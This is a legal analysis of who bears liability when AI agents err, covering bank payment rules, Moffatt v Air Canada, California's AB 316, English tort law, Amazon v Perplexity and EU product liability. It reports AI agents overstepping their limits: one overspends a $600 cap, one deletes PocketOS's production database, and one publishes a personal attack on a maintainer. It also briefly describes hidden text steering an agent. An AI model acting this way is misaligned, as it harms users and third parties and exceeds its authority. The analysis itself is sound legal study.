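Many electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account fall under Regulation E, so the analysis is the same as for a debit card. But the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, explained in a letter to members of Congress that banks treat bank-to-bank wires as outside the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Banks rely instead on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that states have adopted.

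Under Article 4A, the customer usually bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. This can apply even to an order the customer never authorised, with an exception for some outside frauds. Under Citi's online user agreement (2026), customers accept that the bank's procedures are commercially reasonable and are not meant to detect errors in an instruction. An AI agent with the right password and code would pass such a check even if it was paying for a booking with the wrong week and city.

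Some travellers pay for holiday rentals by wire transfer, though few pay airlines that way. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that AI agents looking for lower prices may send payments through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value), which may lack the protections of cards. An AI agent told to minimise the price could give up its user's right to dispute a $1,140 purchase to save a few dollars in fees.

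| What happened | Debit card | Credit card | Wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent ignored the $600 limit | Traveller probably pays $1,140 | Traveller probably pays, but can contest apparent authority | Traveller pays |
| The AI agent misread the date | Traveller probably pays $1,140 | Traveller probably pays | Traveller pays |
| A fraudster stole the payment details | Traveller pays at most $50 if she reports promptly | Traveller pays at most $50 | Traveller usually pays |
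| Hidden text steered the AI agent | Unclear | Unclear, but stronger for her if the seller planted the text | Traveller usually pays |

### How banks and consumer advocates read the rules

The Consumer Bankers Association published its paper in January 2026 after a two-day meeting in autumn 2025. Attendees included JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, PNC, federal regulators, technology companies and the National Consumer Law Center. The Association argues that the usual limits on liability may not apply to AI agents, and that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make".

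The Association nevertheless leaves the hardest questions open, including whether a customer who connects an AI agent to an account has "provided" an access device at all, and what follows if somebody compromises the agent. It calls the position on credit cards "at best, unclear". These doubts deserve some weight because the Association's members would save money if the answers were clearly in their favour. The Association expects no immediate change in federal law and suggests that the industry write private rules covering developers, merchants and banks.

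In its August 2026 letter, the National Consumer Law Center also treats it as an open question who is liable when AI agents spend "in excess of their intended authority", and it wants Congress to monitor how courts answer. The Center argues that consumers must "at a minimum" keep their rights to contest unauthorised payments and errors when AI agents are involved, but it does not cite a court that has already ruled that they do.

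The banks have the better argument on the existing text, at least when an AI agent makes its own mistake. The comment about the family member fits closely, and the bank can't easily know what the customer told the software. But the comment assumes a person the customer knows, can judge and can ask for the money back. An AI agent can make the same mistake for thousands of customers overnight, and banks are better placed than any one customer to spot the pattern. The Association itself credits the 1978 Act with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. The same reasoning supports extending some protection to customers who use AI agents, but a regulator or legislature could do that more cleanly than a court.

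### Banks restrict AI agents and rewrite their terms

By October 2026 the largest American banks were restricting AI agents without waiting for the question of liability to be settled. JPMorgan Chase announced that it would block AI agents from client accounts, and Citi did not allow outside AI agents to log in or make transactions on its digital platforms, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Citi customers could still share read-only information through certain data services. Bank of America was limiting access while it worked out who would be liable for payments that AI authorised, and wanted a human to approve money leaving an account.

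Barmann (2026) reported in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* that banks had already seen AI agents carry out unauthorised activity. Banks also had a commercial reason for caution. Albu reports that US lenders told regulators that AI agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. Customers might welcome that, but banks would lose a cheap source of funding.

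In November Citi added a Section H to its online user agreement, which cautions customers against using third-party AI agents. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". It will also treat as authorized the actions of anyone else who obtains the login details after they have been "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed". The customer is responsible for misunderstood instructions, unintended actions and actions beyond the agent's authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The section does not apply to Citi's own AI tools.

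According to a Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed its customers the same week to warn that they would be responsible for everything an AI assistant does. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November and treat transactions by a customer's representative, including an AI agent, as authorised even if the customer did not want or intend them. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted to make clear that customers who grant an AI agent access are responsible for what happens through it.

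### Can a bank define a theft as authorised?

Federal law limits these contracts. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars a bank from having consumers waive their rights under it, and Regulation E bars a bank from using an agreement to impose more liability for unauthorised transfers than the regulation allows, as Benton notes. A contract can still give consumers more protection than the law requires.

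Citi's term on mistakes by the AI agent will probably be enforceable in many cases, because it is close to the official comment on exceeded authority. If the traveller already has to pay when her AI agent exceeds the $600 limit, she loses nothing under the term. The exception for applicable law further protects Citi.

The term on leaked credentials is much more vulnerable to challenge. Suppose a hacker steals a Citi password from an AI company's servers and empties an account. The customer never dealt with the hacker and gave him no authority. Citi could argue that she made the theft possible by giving the password to the AI agent, but Regulation E does not let the bank hold her liable for more because she was careless. Calling the hacker's transfer "authorized" would impose the extra liability that the regulation forbids. Citi also included an express exception for applicable law in the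 sentence about the AI agent's errors, but not in the sentence about leaks.

Another section of Citi's agreement already treats any access with a customer's credentials as "duly authorized", with no mention of AI. Despite this wording, Regulation E still caps what a consumer owes when a thief uses a stolen password. Section H may therefore change the legal position less than the headlines suggest, although no court or regulator appears to have tested this reading, according to 송's report.

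The section is also limited to AI agents that use Citi Online or the Citi Mobile app. An agent that enters a Citi card number on an airline's checkout page uses neither, so the section probably does not apply to the traveller's ticket. It would apply if the agent logged in to her account and sent the money from there.

Even an unenforceable term can save a bank money. A customer who reads that she authorised everything may never file a dispute, and few people would sue over $1,140 if the bank rejected their dispute. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts. Financial services lawyers also expect court cases, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

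### What a signed mandate can prove

Many of these disputes depend on what the customer allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to create a reliable record of that permission. If the customer is present at the purchase, she signs the exact basket and price. Otherwise, she signs a mandate in advance describing what the AI agent may buy, which can include dates and a maximum price. The signature is cryptographic, so the seller can check that her device produced it and that nobody has altered the mandate since.

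A mandate is most useful before a payment goes through. A seller or card issuer that sees a $600 limit can refuse a $1,140 charge, much as the Mastercard system in the November flight demonstration would block a payment that did not match the user's approval. For this to work, someone in the payment chain has to check the limit and reject the charge.

If the payment goes through anyway, the mandate proves that the AI agent exceeded its authority, but under the official comment a debit card customer still pays in that situation. She would do better to argue that the mandate notified the bank in advance that larger payments were unauthorised. The bank could answer that the comment concerns permission a customer has withdrawn, not a limit set from the start. The mandate should help more with a credit card, because a seller that received the $600 limit can hardly claim that the AI agent appeared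 to have authority to spend $1,140.

A signature cannot show what the traveller meant. If she meant 4 March by "3/4", but the AI agent wrote 3 April in the mandate and she signed without reading it, the record is strong evidence that she asked for the wrong day. The record also cannot show why the agent chose a particular flight. If hidden text steered the agent to a flight within the permitted dates and price, the record looks the same as it would without the interference.

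A mandate also does not determine who pays, so the parties still need a rule. Card networks supply some of these rules. American Express, Discover, Mastercard and Visa voluntarily go beyond federal law and give cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, subject to exceptions. Benton notes that if a bank writes the network's limit into its account agreement, it cannot charge the customer more than that. This could save the traveller the last $50 she would otherwise owe after a theft, but she still has to show that the payment was unauthorised.

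The card networks also run chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank reverses a payment and the seller can contest the reversal. Chargebacks typically cover fraud, processing errors, and goods or services that never arrived or did not match their description. A valid ticket for the day the AI agent selected does not fit easily into any of these categories. The airline can contest the chargeback with the booking record and the fare conditions, and a mandate that matches the booking would strengthen its defence.

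### The rules in Europe

A European traveller has stronger protection when paying. Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, most online payments need strong customer authentication, such as a password combined with a confirmation on the customer's phone. The confirmation must be linked to the amount and payee. If the traveller has to approve €1,140 on her phone, she can notice the price, though not necessarily the date. Some payments are exempt, such as certain low-risk ones, and an AI agent could still make those without her approval.

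Under EU law, if a customer did not consent to a payment, her bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, and after a theft she bears at most €50 of the loss. The bank's record that someone used her card does not necessarily prove that she consented. But she bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her security details, and a bank would argue that giving an AI agent her password was grossly negligent. Britain has kept similar rules, with a limit of £35.

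The directive also contains a refund right that might apply to the ignored $600 limit. It covers payments that the customer authorised if the seller initiated them, the authorisation did not specify the exact amount, and the amount was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. The customer has eight weeks to request the refund. A traveller who gave her AI agent a ceiling of €600 could reasonably say that she did not expect to pay €1,140. The bank might reply that the agent approved the exact amount on her behalf, and the dispute would again depend on whose act the approval was.

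The traveller cannot rely on the 14-day period in which European consumers may withdraw from many online purchases, because it does not cover passenger transport. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that addresses contracts made by AI agents. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments still have to agree on it, so for now she depends on the payment rules, the fare conditions and any claim she has against the company that supplied the AI agent.

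## Can a user or a business say that the AI did it?

A user or a business usually cannot avoid liability by arguing that an AI agent acted on its own. That argument would shift blame to something that has no money and cannot be sued, and courts and legislatures have shown it little sympathy. Defendants succeed more often with a related argument, that they took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what the software would do. The two arguments can sound almost the same in court, so it matters a lot which one a rule excludes.

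### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known attempt at this defence is in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after travel.

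Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars in total and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The famous phrase "separate legal entity" is his summary of the airline's argument. Taken literally, that argument would also have excused the airline from liability for what its human staff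 told customers.

Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

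This was a small-claims decision and binds no other court. Travel Market Report's *A Legal Analysis of the Air Canada A.I. Chatbot Decision* compares the tribunal to an American small claims court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, and it gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. An airline that produced its contract terms and chatbot test records might do better.

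The chatbot also only gave advice, and Moffatt bought the ticket. The reasoning extends easily to an airline's own AI agent that issues the wrong ticket, because that agent is equally part of the airline's service. It is less useful for holding a traveller responsible for an AI agent that runs on another company's software. English law would probably treat a case like Moffatt's similarly. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a company can be liable for a chatbot's false statement if the company adopted or authorised the statement or held it out as its own.

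### What California forbids

California put the rule into a statute with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, which the governor approved in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which clearly includes an AI agent that books flights.

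The section applies to users, deployers and developers alike, so none of them can blame the software. A defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence about the comparative fault of other people or companies, which a court uses to divide the loss according to each party's share of the blame. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on these defences, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

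Suppose a landlord's AI agent turns off the heating in an empty flat in January, and a pipe bursts and floods the tenant below. The landlord cannot defend himself by saying that the software made the decision. He can dispute causation by arguing that the boiler failed the same night and the pipe would have burst anyway. He can raise comparative fault by arguing that the developer had sent out a faulty update. He can also dispute foreseeability by arguing that the system had worked perfectly for three winters and nobody could have expected this.

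The last argument, about foreseeability, comes close to the forbidden defence. That defence treats the AI agent as an independent actor whose decision ends the landlord's responsibility, as a stranger's crime sometimes would. The foreseeability argument concerns what a careful person in the landlord's position would have expected. It should get weaker over time, because every publicised failure makes the next one easier to foresee.

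The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 creates no new claim, and the tenant still has to prove everything her claim requires, such as the landlord's carelessness. It also gives no formula for dividing the loss between a landlord and a developer who blame each other.

### English law without vicarious liability

England has no equivalent statute, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026 reaches much the same result from existing law. The statement is not law, but courts will probably take it seriously, partly because the Taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

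The document defines AI simply as autonomous technology. Autonomy creates the legal difficulty because the link between input and output is unpredictable, the system's reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited control over the result.

An AI agent is not a person, so nobody is vicariously liable for it, and a business that replaces staff with software could end up with less liability for the same accident. If a warehouse employee carelessly drives a forklift into a visitor, the employer is liable even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well. If an AI agent steers the forklift, the visitor has to show that the business itself was careless, for example in choosing or testing the system.

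Non-delegable duties close part of this gap. A person who owes one can hand the work to somebody else but stays responsible for how it turns out. Employers owe their workers a safe system of work, and hospitals owe patients a similar duty over their treatment. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the party that owes the duty is likely to be liable for harm from an AI system even if it was not negligent in allowing the system's use. Its example is an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys an AI diagnostic tool. The Trust cannot escape a patient's claim by blaming a defect on the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the Trust has taken on.

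Non-delegable duties are rare (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026, *New tech, old law part 2*). The leading case is the Supreme Court's decision in *Woodland v Essex*, about a pupil injured in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. Its test mainly protects people who are vulnerable or dependent on the defendant, such as pupils and patients, so it is unlikely to help a traveller with the wrong ticket.

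*Woodland* also required the contractor to have been negligent, and software cannot be negligent. A court that followed the Taskforce would have to find that the developer was careless, ask whether a human who produced the same output would have been careless, or drop the requirement.

### Proving what caused the loss

A claimant in negligence normally has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The opacity of AI agents makes this harder to show, but the drafters think English law already deals with similar problems in other fields.

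In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, the Court of Appeal held that a judge should view the claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's own breach has made proof difficult. The case concerned a seaman's hearing loss, and his employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes how this could apply to a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs, or a professional who should have written down why they trusted an output, but did not. If a business turns off its AI agent's logs, the missing records may therefore count against it.

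Experts can also fill gaps by experiment. If an AI agent gets the date wrong in 30 of 1,000 repeated bookings, a court learns that the error recurs and that testing would probably have revealed it, though not exactly what happened in the disputed booking.

Sometimes no amount of evidence would show what caused the harm. In *Fairchild*, an asbestos case, science could not identify which exposure had caused the disease, so the House of Lords let claimants succeed by showing that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk of it. The drafters suggest only that the opacity of AI "might" lead a court to approach causation differently. English judges have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, so a claimant would be unwise to depend on it.

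The drafters are more confident about a second principle, material contribution to damage. When several parties each breach a duty and together cause a single harm, but no one breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it, the claimant has to show only that a defendant's breach made a material contribution. This could help a claimant when a developer, a data supplier and a deployer were all careless and each points out that the loss might have happened without its own carelessness.

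In English law, if an adult carelessly leaves a child with matches and the child starts a fire, the child's choice usually does not break the chain of causation, even if it was deliberate. The drafters compare an autonomous AI to the child, so a defendant would struggle to argue that the AI agent's "decision" came between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. But a claimant still has to prove that the person who deployed the AI agent was careless.

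A defendant can also ask the court to reduce the damages because the claimant was careless too, which English lawyers call contributory negligence. The statement's example is a person who asks an AI to plan a driving route, knows that the route has serious and avoidable hazards, follows it anyway and suffers harm. The example depends on the driver knowing about the hazards. If a user never looked at an AI agent's plan, the defendant would have to argue that failing to look was itself careless.

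### Treating the AI agent like an employee

Yao would apply American employment rules to AI agents. Under these rules, an employer's liability depends on how far the employee strayed from the job. If a courier stops for coffee on her round and hits a cyclist, most courts would call this a "detour", and the employer stays liable. If she abandons her round and drives 100 miles to see a friend, she is on a "frolic", and the employer is not liable for harm she causes on that trip.

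Yao's paper turns this into a scheme for sorting cases by how far the harmful step strayed from what the user authorised. It relies on the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the AI agent's outputs and the tools it used. A court would ask whether the log contains an overall goal from the user, whether a chain of subtasks connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the step was risky, for instance because it was irreversible or affected other people, and whether the agent asked for confirmation first.

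| What the log shows | Example | Rule that Yao borrows | Who would mainly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user controlled each step | The traveller picks a fare and the software fills in the form | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| The AI agent chose its own means to the user's goal | It spends $1,140 because it finds no seat under $600 | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, with a share for a user who gave blanket authority |
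| A person followed the AI's advice | A lawyer files court decisions that the software invented | Professional negligence and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, or the developer if the software hid its uncertainty |
| The AI agent pursued a goal that nobody gave it | It starts buying tickets to resell | Frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

The second row matters most for unreviewed actions. A client who hires an independent contractor specifies the result, leaves the method to the contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao thinks a person who says "book me a flight" is in the same position. A developer or deployer that let the AI agent spend money without a cap or a request for confirmation should be liable for that risky method.

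The frolic rule fits an AI agent poorly. It makes sense for a courier because she had her own reasons for the trip and the injured person can sue her. An AI agent has no private purposes and no assets to pay damages. If the user's liability ends, the victim can seek compensation only from the developer, and product liability law may not cover software or purely financial loss.

The control test could also reward carelessness. The less a user specifies, the more the AI agent looks like an independent contractor and the less the user is liable. Yao partly addresses this by assigning some of the blame to users who knowingly grant blanket authority, but a user is still better off being vague than giving detailed instructions that turn out badly.

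In California the frolic argument might also conflict with AB 316, since a user who says the AI agent abandoned its task is more or less saying that it caused the harm autonomously. The user could reply that the plaintiff has to prove the scope of the task, so disputing it is not a "defense." That reply has some technical merit, but it would let users bring back the excuse the legislature meant to remove.

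The emphasis on logs is the most useful part of the scheme, and a court could adopt it without the employment analogy. A log can show whether the user set a limit, whether the AI agent asked for approval and which tool it used. Yao would let a court hold a missing or selective log against whoever controlled the logging, much as English courts can under *Keefe*. Logs are less reliable evidence of why the agent acted. If an AI agent writes that it bought the ticket because the fare was about to rise, that explanation is another output of the software whose behaviour is in dispute.

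### Amazon v Perplexity

In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a federal appeals court considered who acts when an AI agent acts. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI agent called the Assistant, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there at the customer's direction. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and refused to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

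On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order pending a full decision. The judge thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order never took effect because courts stayed it during the appeal.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, vacated the order. The federal Act punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that only a person can do that. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court decided that the customer, rather than Perplexity, had accessed the computer.

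That choice depended on how the software works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser then carries out those instructions. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. In the earlier case *Facebook v Power Ventures*, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

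The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act, which carries criminal penalties, could make ordinary shoppers criminals. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too, partly because it rested on the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best product or price.

The ruling is narrow. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", the judges wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. The result under the same Act might also differ for a more autonomous AI agent, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website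 directly.

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of judges, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If Amazon proves that the judges misunderstood how the Assistant works, it may be able to reopen the question of who accessed its site.

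### What the ruling could mean for users

If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be the one breaking its rules. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks how the decision affects Perplexity's customers and whether Amazon could now sue them. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon has already begun to use those terms. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

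The realistic risk for an ordinary shopper is losing their account. Amazon would struggle to prove much financial loss from one customer's purchases, and a civil claim under the federal Act requires at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The Ninth Circuit also said in *Power Ventures* that breaking a website's terms does not violate the Act on its own. But Power Ventures lost because it carried on after Facebook told it to stop, so a customer who gets around Amazon's message is in a weaker position than one who never saw it.

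The decision could matter more under other statutes. Many laws apply to a person who "knows" or "intends" something, and the law firm Shumaker expects that courts will have to decide whose conduct and intent are behind an AI agent's actions. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for the cheapest blender, and the agent logs in to a shop that bans AI agents and that the user has never mentioned. Calling the agent a tool makes the login the user's act, but it does not show that the user intended to enter that shop. If the law requires knowledge or fault, the user may therefore not be liable for that act.

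The result may also depend on engineering that users never see. If an AI agent runs in the developer's data centre and contacts the shop directly, the developer may be the one accessing the shop. Two people could therefore type the same instruction into two similar products and face different legal risks.

### The PocketOS database

In 2026 a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, which held the live data its service depended on. Unlike Moffatt, PocketOS was itself using the AI, so the question of blame arises twice.

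Customers who lost data or business would claim against PocketOS first. Neither AB 316 nor ordinary contract law would let PocketOS defend itself by saying that the AI agent deleted the data. If PocketOS had promised to keep the data safe, the customers might not need to prove carelessness. PocketOS would do better to rely on any limit on liability in its customer contracts.

PocketOS could then seek compensation from the supplier of the coding agent. In California, the supplier could not blame the software's autonomy either, but it could argue that PocketOS had given the agent more access than the task needed or had kept no separate backup. Under comparative fault or contributory negligence, either failure could reduce the compensation PocketOS receives, and the supplier's contract might reduce it further.

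Yao's questions help here because deleting live data is irreversible. If the log connects the deletion to an ordinary task, such as fixing an error, the AI agent chose a bad method for an authorised goal, and the main issue is why nothing made it ask first. PocketOS would bear more of the loss if it had turned off a confirmation step, and the supplier would bear more if it had never built one. The frolic rule would apply only if the deletion had no connection to the task, so choosing a disastrous method would not be enough.

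### The attack on a software maintainer

The second incident hurt an outsider. In February 2026 a software maintainer, who reviews proposed changes to a shared program, reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after its contribution was rejected. According to Yao, the operator had told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog. The operator gave it few instructions and did not read the post before it went up.

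The operator "used" the AI, so California's AB 316 would rule out the defence that the AI wrote the post on its own. The operator could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack. That argument is fairly weak from someone who told software to argue about code and blog without supervision, though it was stronger in February than it would be now that the incident is public.

The maintainer would then have to prove defamation. American law requires a false statement of fact, and a private individual must show that the publisher was at least negligent about whether it was true. If the maintainer counts as a public figure in the dispute, he must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. An operator who never read the post did not know its contents, so the maintainer would have to argue that publishing unread posts about real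 people is itself reckless.

Under the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's approach, a person publishes a statement if they participated in or authorised its publication. Mishcon de Reya lists two facts that make this more likely: the person reviewed the output by hand, or deliberately deployed the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. The operator did no review, and may not have been running a business. If only review counted, an operator who read a post before it went up would take on more risk than one who didn't, which would give operators a reason not to check. A court could avoid this by holding that an operator who sets up an AI agent to blog has authorised its posts, whether or not they read them.

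Yao splits the incident into three stages. The operator authorised the goal, the AI agent departed from it by turning criticism into an attack, and the system published the attack without anyone's approval. The operator's share of responsibility depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may bear the larger share if the system allowed publication without any check. Yao adds that permission to "send replies autonomously" does not cover inventing damaging facts about someone.

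The stages explain what went wrong, but the maintainer can't use them to work out whom to sue, because he does not have the log. He would probably start with the operator, if he could find out who that is.

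## When is the company that built the agent liable?

The developer is most likely to be liable when its AI agent injures somebody and the law treats the software as a product. In that case, the victim may not have to prove that the developer was careless. If the victim only loses money, they usually have to rely on a contract, which the developer or deployer probably wrote.

### What counts as a defect

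American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. A design defect affects every unit. Depending on the state, the claimant must show either that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger, or that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A product has a warning defect if its maker failed to tell people about a danger they needed to know about.

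AI agents rarely have manufacturing defects, because every customer gets the same software and an agent that books the wrong date is usually running as its developer built it. A corrupted update that reached only some customers would be a better example of a manufacturing defect.

Failure-to-warn claims are easier to make, but a warning does little when no one reviews the agent's actions. Telling users that "AI can make mistakes" helps someone about to read a draft much more than someone whose agent acts while they are asleep.

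The remaining type of defect is a design defect. The usual test is whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, so a single failure in 10,000 uses does not by itself make an AI agent defective. Suppose a symptom-checking agent wrongly tells 1 user in 10,000 to stay at home, and passing every report of chest pain to a nurse would cut that to 1 in 100,000. Over a million users, the safer design would prevent 90 dangerous errors. The developer would have to argue that the nurses cost too much or that the delay would harm other patients.

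The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) argues that generative AI may not suit this analysis, because no particular piece of programming produces a particular output. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that developers do not know at a precise level why a model makes the choices it does. A claimant therefore can't point to a faulty line of code. But much of an AI agent's design lies outside the model. An engineer can add a spending limit or a confirmation screen without knowing why the model chose one flight over another, so claimants may find it easier to propose a safer design for an AI agent than for a chatbot.

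Product law also has a malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself when such accidents do not normally happen without one. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should adopt a similar doctrine in negligence cases involving AI models. This would help most with bizarre failures, because even a well-designed AI agent could make an ordinary error, such as choosing a poor travel connection.

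### Europe makes software a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

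The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the new rules could exclude many AI agents already in use. But a substantial modification can make an old product count as new, and an update or an AI system's continued learning can be enough. If a developer replaces the model inside an AI agent marketed in 2025, and the change increases the danger in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, the new rules should apply.

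A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what other products it connects to and whether it can keep learning. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer that tells users to check every result may still be liable if users predictably stop checking.

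### Who can be sued in Europe

The injured person can sue the manufacturer, which includes the software developer and any company that puts its own name on the product. A clinic chain that sells a symptom checker under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if another firm wrote all the software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same rule to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand.

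The company that supplied the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The injured person can claim the whole loss from either company and leave them to divide it between themselves. The model developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product, for example because the clinic chain removed a safety check.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This matters because many AI developers are American or Chinese. Distributors become liable if they fail to identify a responsible company in the EU, or their own supplier, within a month of being asked.

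A business that substantially modifies a product and puts it back into service also becomes a manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a general office assistant to read scans would probably qualify. It is less clear whether writing a long set of instructions for the assistant modifies it at all.

### Proving a defect inside a model

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because the developer holds most of the evidence, European Union law allows a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents and present them in a form that a non-specialist can follow. The court can protect trade secrets, but secrecy does not automatically excuse a refusal.

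If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. An AI system that lacks the logging required by law falls under the rule on safety breaches. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

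The most important presumption for AI applies when a case is so complex that the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving it, even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. They can establish that the case is hard to prove without explaining how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with test results showing that the agent handled thousands of similar cases correctly.

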